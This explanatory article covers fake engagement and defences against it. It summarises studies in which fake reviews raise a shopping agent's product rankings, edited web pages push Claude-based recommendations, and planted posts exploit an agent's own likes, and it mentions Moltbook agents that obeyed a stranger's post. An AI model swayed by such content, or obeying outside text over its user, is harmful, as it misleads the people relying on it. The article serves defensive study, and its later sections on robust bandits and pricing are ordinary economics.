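*ANTIDOTE* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested how empty praise in reviews affects an agent's product rankings, using 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. It added a sentence of general praise, with no information about the product, to some reviews of the product that the agent had ranked last in its category. The product rose in the ranking, and it rose further as more reviews contained such praise. Only about 20% of the original review text concerned specific features, so empty praise would not look out of place.

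In a stronger attack, they added invented claims about the product's features. Their defence uses a language model to extract each claim, such as "boils quickly", and to merge claims that mean the same thing. The agent then sees a list in which

claim = 1 if at least one review makes it, 0 if none does

so 200 reviews that say a kettle boils quickly count no more than one. The defence keeps positive and negative claims separate and ignores praise that mentions no feature.

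The table shows how many places the bottom product rose when the agent used GPT-5.5. The categories contained about 50 products on average.

| Reviews with invented claims | No defence | Guarded prompt | Claims merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 60% | 28 | 25 | 13 |
| 100% | 40 | 37 | 14 |

Merging greatly reduced the benefit of repeating a claim but hardly helped against the first fake reviews. It doesn't test whether claims are true, so a single fake review can still put a false claim on the list. Merging worked better against empty praise. Even when every review contained some, the bottom product rose only two places.

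Merging also discards useful information. If 300 customers report that a kettle's lid leaks, the agent receives the complaint once, just as it would if a rival had invented it in a single review. Counting each claim only once could therefore make it easier to damage a competitor, although Hou and colleagues tested only attempts to promote products. When there was no attack, another language model judged the agent's recommendations to be slightly better with merging. Merging raised the amount of text processed by about 70% and the waiting time from 20 to 23 seconds.

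The experiment changed existing reviews, whereas a real seller would usually have to add new ones. The products averaged about 63 reviews. If all 63 were genuine, a seller would need to add about 16 fakes to make up 20% of the total, and could never reach 100% by adding more. The 20% results are therefore the most relevant to an established product, and merging improved those results least. A new product whose seller had bought all of its reviews would be closer to the 100% case.

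Agents that search the wider web also read pages that businesses control. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) saved the pages that two Claude models had found when asked for things like the best hotels in a place. They then gave another language model up to 20 attempts to edit one of those pages to promote a chosen business. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. Successful edits worked again about 80% of the time in new sessions.

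Simply stating that the business was the best, or putting it at the top of a list, generally worked better than addressing instructions to the model. A filter that looks only for hidden instructions would miss many of these edits. The edits are false advertising, not fake engagement, but their success suggests that an agent may accept a ranking it reads on one page, whatever the evidence behind it. The test used a fixed set of pages, so it doesn't show whether an edited page would still appear in a live search.

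### When an agent's own likes work against it

Some people let agents run their social media accounts, and the likes those agents give affect what they see next. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated a feed that scores each post by

score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and 0.60 to the recent likes. It scores 0.80 × 1.60, or 1.28. A planted post that fits the profile less well (0.70) but resembles the recent likes more closely (0.90) scores 0.70 × 1.90, or 1.33, and ranks higher.

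The attacker planted 200 posts in five stages among about 2,000 ordinary ones. The first stage closely matched the agent's interests, and each later stage matched them a little less. As the agent liked posts from one stage, the feed showed it more from the next. Across six language models, posts from the last stage first filled half of the feed after about 180 to 250 rounds of browsing on average. The likes also made candidates for the feed out of 48 to 68 planted posts that were otherwise too far from the profile to qualify.

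The planted posts worked even though the GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek v4 Pro agents liked them only about as often as ordinary posts.

These likes came from the victim's own agent, without anyone buying likes or opening fake accounts, so detectors that look for groups of fake accounts would find nothing. Such detectors could also miss the votes of Moltbook agents that obeyed a stranger's post. But the attack was easier in the simulation than it would be on most platforms, because the attacker knew the user's profile and the feed ignored popularity, the age of posts and other people's likes. The feed also removed posts the agent had already liked, which made room for the next stage.

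## Learning rules and designs that make faking less profitable

Fake engagement gets harder to detect as agents behave more like people. In addition to detecting fakes, a platform can also change its rules so that the ones it misses earn less. It can change what it charges for a click, how quickly its software acts on new data, and how much weight it gives each account.

### Pricing a click by the wait before it

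In the one-slot auction that Immorlica and colleagues analyse, the winner's price per click is the rival's score (bid times click-through rate) divided by the winner's own estimated click-through rate. A fake click therefore costs the winner money at once, but it also raises that estimate, which lowers the price of later clicks. Immorlica and colleagues looked for ways of estimating the rate that make these two effects cancel out.

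They found that click-based estimators do this. Such an estimator takes a weighted average over past impressions, and the weight of each impression depends only on how many clicks have come since. Time and the number of later impressions don't matter. The simplest version looks at a single gap between clicks. If a click comes on the 50th impression after the previous click, the estimated rate is 1 in 50, and

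price of a click = rival's score × impressions since the previous click

Suppose the rival's score is $0.02 per impression. An ad gets 100 real impressions, with real clicks on the 50th and the 100th. Just after the first real click, a faker loads the ad eight times and clicks each time. The table compares the advertiser's bill with what it would be on a network that keeps its estimated click rate fixed at 2% and so charges $1.00 for every click.

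| | Impressions since previous click | Fixed 2% estimate | Click-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First real click | 50 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Eight fake clicks | 1 each | $8.00 | $0.16 |
| Second real click | 50 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | 108 | $10.00 | $2.16 |

The click-based total is 108 impressions at 2 cents each, because the price of each click can be spread over the impressions since the previous click. Each impression then accounts for 2 cents and is counted only once, since only one click can be the next one after it. If the estimator averages over several gaps, an impression accounts for part of the price of several later clicks, but the parts still add up to 2 cents.

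Immorlica and colleagues use this argument to prove a general theorem. Suppose a faker inserts fake impressions, up to any fixed share of the total, and clicks on whichever of them he likes. The advertiser's expected payment per impression then rises by at most o(1), an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of impressions grows. The theorem requires the weights on older clicks to fall off fast enough, but it holds even against a faker who knows every past and future click.

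An average over a fixed number of recent impressions doesn't have this property. A faker can click on all of his impressions in one window and none in the next. The estimate lags behind the current click-through rate, so clicks are expensive when there are many and cheap when there are few. By the formula in the proof, if the real click-through rate is 2% and a tenth of impressions are fake, the advertiser pays about 28% more per impression.

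The click-based rule reduces a dishonest publisher's income but doesn't eliminate it. With a 70% share, the publisher in the example gets 1.4 cents per fake click instead of 70 cents. A hired worker's click costs about 0.28 cents, so faking is still profitable if the network accepts more than a fifth of the clicks. An agent that costs one cent per page is profitable only if the network accepts more than 71% of its clicks. The publisher might fake impressions instead, since each one lengthens the wait before the next click and adds the same 2 cents to the advertiser's bill. Scripts can load pages for about 0.12 cents each, so an agent's more convincing clicks would rarely be worth the extra cost.

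The theorem limits the advertiser's bill but not the damage to the ranking. It assumes that the same advertiser keeps the slot throughout and that the rival's score stays the same. In the example, each of the eight fake clicks puts the ad's estimated click rate at 100%, which would lift the ad above almost any competitor. Averaging over the last 100 clicks makes the estimate much steadier. If those clicks took 5,000 impressions, eight fakes raise it only from 2% to 2.17%, though that could still decide a close auction. The rule also benefits an advertiser who fakes clicks on its own ad to raise its rank, because each fake adds only 2 cents to its bill.

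### Paying for sales instead of clicks

Advertisers can also pay only when a click leads to a sale. Suppose a shop pays publishers 10% of the price of each $50 kettle they help to sell. A faker who buys a kettle to earn the $5 commission has still spent $45 and has an unwanted kettle to resell. Returning the kettle for a refund doesn't help if the shop pays commissions only after the return period ends.

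Fakers can still use stolen cards, or claim credit for sales that would have happened anyway, as some ad networks did with app installs. Paying per sale therefore works best when the shop can tell which visits caused purchases.

It also gives advertisers a new way to cheat, because they report the sales and can leave some out. Immorlica and colleagues suggest estimating the sale rate in the same way as the click rate. Suppose the rival's score is again 2 cents per impression and an ad produces ten sales in 10,000 impressions. The average wait for a sale is 1,000 impressions, so each sale costs $20 on average, for a total of $200. If the advertiser reports only five sales, the average wait doubles to 2,000 impressions, each reported sale costs $40, and the total is still $200. As with clicks, this assumes the advertiser keeps the slot.

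The change moves risk from advertisers to publishers. A site may earn nothing when its readers compare kettles there and buy one in a shop a month later. Sellers of rarely bought goods have too few sales to learn from, and a campaign to make a brand better known may not aim for immediate sales.

Capable agents make it riskier to pay for clicks or enquiries, because they can compare products and fill in forms as a real customer would. They don't make purchases any cheaper, so of the designs discussed here, payment by sale probably depends least on how well a fake imitates a person, as long as the sale costs the faker more than the commission.

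### How a few fake rewards mislead a bandit algorithm

Likes, votes and headline tests involve no sale that a site could wait for, so the learning software itself has to tolerate some fakes. Theorists model this with a corruption budget C, the total amount by which an adversary can alter the rewards that a bandit algorithm sees. Faking a click uses one unit, and so does hiding a real one. Theorists measure the damage as regret, roughly the number of clicks the site loses by not always showing the best option.

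One standard algorithm shows all options in turn and keeps a margin of error around each option's average reward. When the top of one option's range falls below the bottom of another's, the algorithm drops the lower one for good. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that a faker can get the best option dropped by corrupting a small number of early rounds. One margin from their paper, without any allowance for fakes, is

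margin = √(log(2KT ÷ δ) ÷ n)

where K is the number of options, T the number of visitors, δ the accepted chance of failure and n the number of times the option has appeared.

Suppose a site tests two headlines on a million visitors, with a 5% chance of failure. If a faker makes it look as if everyone clicks on the worse headline and nobody clicks on the better one, the algorithm drops the better one after showing each 73 times. The site then shows the worse headline to everybody else and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The faker has to control 146 of the million visits, or 166 if there are ten million.

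If the site knows the budget for fakes, C, it can add C ÷ n to each margin after n showings. With a budget of 200, the extra margin after 73 showings is 2.7, which is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1, so the algorithm can't drop anything yet. But this makes the site test poor headlines for longer even if no fakes arrive, and the site rarely knows C in advance.

### Learning at several speeds

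The main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues works without being given C. It keeps several separate records of the same options, picks one record at random for each visitor, and updates only that record after the visit. At least half of the visitors are assigned to the first record, a quarter to the second and about one in 1,000 to the tenth. If a faker alters 1,000 rewards, about one of them enters the tenth record.

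The first record learns quickly and is easy to fool. The tenth learns slowly, but when it drops an option, all the faster records must drop it too. If a fast record has wrongly kept only the worse headline, it then has nothing left to show, and the algorithm uses a slower record instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is

O( Σ [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T] / Δ(a) · log(KT/δ) )

The sum covers every option a except the best, Δ(a) is the gap between the average reward of a and that of the best option, and O(…) means the formula leaves out constant factors.

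Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the damage with an algorithm that never drops an option completely. It works in periods that grow roughly fourfold, shows seemingly weak options less often, and bases each period's choices on data from the period before. A burst of fakes can mislead it for a while, but the best option keeps getting some impressions and can recover. Its regret, again with probability at least 1 − δ, is

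O( K·C + Σ (log T / Δᵢ) · log((K/δ)·log T) )

where i stands for each option except the best. The main improvement is that the formula no longer divides C by the gaps. Suppose there are ten headlines and nine trail the best by one percentage point. If we ignore constants and logarithms, each unit of corruption adds 9,000 to the older bound and 10 to the newer one.

However, the constants printed in the paper are large enough to matter in practice. With ten headlines, a million visitors and a 5% chance of failure, the first period lasts about 106,000 visits, during which the algorithm shows all ten headlines about equally often. Gupta and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, and a site would presumably use smaller ones.

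*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) removes the factor K and gives a bound of O(log T + C). No algorithm can achieve a bound that grows more slowly than in proportion to C. Gupta and colleagues show why with an example in which one option always earns a click and the other never does. If a faker randomly swaps their rewards during the first 2C visits, which uses about C units, no algorithm can tell the options apart until the swapping stops.

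### Fakers who look before they click

Both of these algorithms are designed for a faker who must choose the corruption before knowing which option the next visitor will get. But a bot that loads a page can see the headline before choosing what to fake. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) study this stronger faker in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. If the algorithm is given the budget, the damage grows as K·C. If it isn't, their best additive bound is √(K·T) + K·C², again ignoring constants and logarithms. About √T altered rewards, or 1,000 for a million visitors, can then be enough to make such an algorithm lose a number of clicks proportional to its whole audience.

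Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar limit for algorithms that use features shared by several options. They also proved that an algorithm can't avoid this limit without performing worse on traffic with no fakes.

This model also gives the faker too much power by letting him alter what a real visitor did, whereas a click farm can only add visits of its own. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a faker who can only add records, with ordinary values such as a click or a one-star rating. It shows that he can still push several standard algorithms towards a chosen option in nearly every round, using fakes whose number, as a share of the audience, shrinks towards zero as the audience grows.

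Ranked lists are harder to protect because many people look only at the top. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) considers two products and customers who never look at the second position. Fake users arrive early, click on the worse product and ignore the better one. Once the worse product is on top, real customers provide no evidence about the better one, so the wrong ranking can last. The number of fake users needed grows only as log² T.

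Golrezaei and colleagues propose comparing products in pairs and permanently ranking one above another only when the evidence is too strong for the fakes to explain. If the platform knows the number of fakes F, its regret is O(log T + F). If it doesn't know F, it can learn at several speeds, much as Lykouris and colleagues do, with regret of O(F log T). These formulas treat the number of products and the gaps between them as fixed.

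A newer ranking method splits each item's record into small blocks of visits and checks whether most visits in each block brought a click. A few fakes can change only a few blocks. In *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025), Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues tested the method on data from Yelp, MovieLens and LastFM and reported 91.6% less regret after 40,000 rounds than an earlier method designed to tolerate fakes. The method seems less suited to advertising. At a click-through rate of 2%, even with blocks of just three visits, only about one in 850 would have a majority of clicks, so most blocks would look the same for good and bad ads.

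### Whether the corruption budget can stay small

These guarantees are useful only if C is small compared with the most the site could lose without them. Suppose two headlines have click-through rates of 2% and 1%. Showing the worse one to a million visitors loses 10,000 clicks, so a guarantee of losing at most about C clicks is worthless once C reaches 10,000. Fake engagement on that scale can be cheap, since €10 bought 10,000 likes in NATO's 2022 test.

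Fakes that keep arriving cause the same problem on a site of any size. Gupta and colleagues show that their bound grows in proportion to the audience if a fixed share of rounds is corrupt. If that share is 1%, a million visitors produce 10,000 corrupt rounds, which again equals the most the site could lose. In general, the guarantee stops helping when the share of fakes reaches the gap between the options' click-through rates, and many real gaps are smaller than one percentage point.

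A small C is plausible when a few hundred fakes hit a new headline in a burst, and robust algorithms are most useful in such cases. It is much less plausible for a popular search term or a product whose seller buys clicks every day. C counts only the fakes that get past the platform's filters, so good detection helps keep it small enough for the guarantee to be useful. If an agent's clicks pass as human more often than a script's, C rises in the same proportion, even if the agent sends no more clicks.

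### Making accounts earn their influence

These bandit algorithms treat a click from an unknown account like any other, but recommender systems can also learn which accounts to trust. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami summarize the influence limiter, a method they published in 2007. It checks how much each account's past ratings helped predict what a particular user would like.

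Whenever an account rates a film, the system notes how its prediction for Ana changes. If Ana later rates the film herself, the system can calculate whether the account made the prediction better or worse. It then limits the account's effect on the next film so that

greatest possible harm = net help so far + c ÷ n

where n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand and c is the total harm it will accept from all of them.

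Suppose the system predicts the chance that Ana will like a film and measures its error as the squared difference between that prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't. With n = 1,000 and c = 10, a new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. If the current prediction is 50%, the account can raise it only to about 51%. If Ana likes the film, the error falls and the account's allowance nearly doubles. An account that is right every time needs five such ratings before it can raise a prediction from 50% to 70%.

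No attacker with up to n accounts can do more than c of net harm to Ana's predictions, however many ratings they give. But honest newcomers' useful ratings hardly count at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows as log(n ÷ c), and that no method with the same protection can do fundamentally better. If the system in the example had to withstand 10,000 fake accounts, a perfect newcomer would need nine good ratings instead of five. That is a modest increase for tenfold protection, but a real newcomer would need more than nine because nobody is always right. If an attacker could open unlimited accounts, the system would have to ignore everyone's ratings.

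The influence limiter counts only the immediate effect of a rating. A fake rating can also mislead the system about later films, and Resnick and Sami left that problem open. The method also needs Ana to rate films herself, which many users rarely do.

A faker can also earn influence honestly and then sell it. At one cent per rating, an account might spend five cents helping Ana with five films nobody has paid to promote, then use the allowance it earns to push a sixth. By the system's measure, she is no worse off overall, but the sixth film's promoter still gets what it paid for. Copying popular opinion won't earn the allowance, because a rating that doesn't change the prediction gets no credit. The faker has to judge Ana's taste before others do, which is hard for a simple script but may be feasible for a language-model agent.

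The choice of recommender also affects how easily it can be manipulated. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) found that common nearest-neighbour methods, which rely on the most similar users or items, can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while two classes they call linear and asymptotically linear were relatively robust. A platform can switch from nearest-neighbour methods to one of these classes without judging individual accounts, so it doesn't have to hold back newcomers.

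### What a thousand counted likes would cost

Platforms can also use simpler rules, such as waiting before they count a like, giving new accounts less weight, or allowing only one account per person. Proof of personhood can help enforce the last rule. An organization checks that someone is a unique person, for example by using an identity document or iris scan, and issues a digital credential. Cryptography can let a site confirm that the holder has no other account there without learning the holder's name.

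The table gives a rough price for 1,000 likes at full weight, assuming that a new account costs 10 cents and gives one like, and that people rent out their credentials for $10. The rental price and the one-tenth weight are made up. The share of likes lost during the wait comes from the NATO centre's 2025 test, in which about a third of the bought engagement had disappeared after four weeks.

| Rule | What the faker needs | Cost |
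|---|---|---|
| Every like counts at once | 1,000 new accounts | $100 |
| Likes count after four weeks | 1,500 new accounts | $150 |
| New accounts count one-tenth | 10,000 new accounts | $1,000 |
| One account per verified person | 1,000 rented credentials | $10,000 |

Waiting to count new engagement raises the price of faking it least, because the delay only gives existing detectors more time. It also does little where removal is slow, as it was for bought reviews on Amazon and fake views on YouTube. A delay long enough to catch those fakes would make the ranking useless for news and hurt new musicians, because engagement from their first genuine fans wouldn't count for weeks. A platform could reduce this harm by letting new likes immediately affect only a small part of its recommendations.

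An agent can wait as easily as a script can, so whether a delay works against it depends on what the platform learns in the meantime. A few more weeks of browsing might make the agent's account look more genuine, but they also give its owner more time to use the account for other customers, which helps detectors that look for groups of accounts.

### Aged accounts and verified people

Giving more weight to older accounts forces fakers to wait, buy accounts with a history or take over real ones. Suppose an account needs a year of daily activity to get full weight, and an agent can provide this for one cent a day. The account then costs about $3.75, including the 10 cents to open it, and 1,000 of them cost $3,750. That is more than the $1,000 for 10,000 new accounts, but the seller can reuse the aged accounts. After four orders they are cheaper, and over 100 orders they cost $37.50 per order.

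Scripts can also keep accounts active, but an agent can give an account a history that looks like that of a jazz fan or a parent. A platform that considers the quality of an account's history as well as its age may therefore still give that account full weight. Hijacked accounts already have real histories and need no preparation.

Account weighting is unfair to people who have just joined and to those who open new accounts to protect their privacy. It can also bias the ranking towards what long-standing users like. A game popular with teenagers who joined last month would rank lower than one equally popular with long-standing users.

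Proof of personhood raises the price more because the faker has to find another person for each account. But people who need money may rent their credentials to fakers, just as workers on small-task sites have opened accounts for others. The seller can also use a rented credential for many customers. If a credential serves 100 orders before the platform bans it, the cost per order falls from $10,000 to $100, the same as with no defence.

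Limiting each person to one account therefore works best together with good detection. A faker can replace a banned 10-cent account within minutes, but has to recruit somebody else to replace a verified person's account. The limit also makes mistaken bans much more serious, because an innocent person can't open another account and could lose access to many sites if they share their lists of banned credentials.

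People without identity documents or access to a scanner could be shut out, and others may not want to give anyone their biometric data. A platform could let unverified people read and post but not count their likes in its rankings. Their tastes would then have no influence on what it recommends.

A verified account can still give a fake like, because click-farm workers are real people, and so are those who let an agent run their account in return for a monthly payment. Agents make such rentals easier because the owner no longer has to click and the renter no longer has to pay for clicking by the hour. Platforms that bar verified people from using agents also shut out those who want an agent to shop or read for them.
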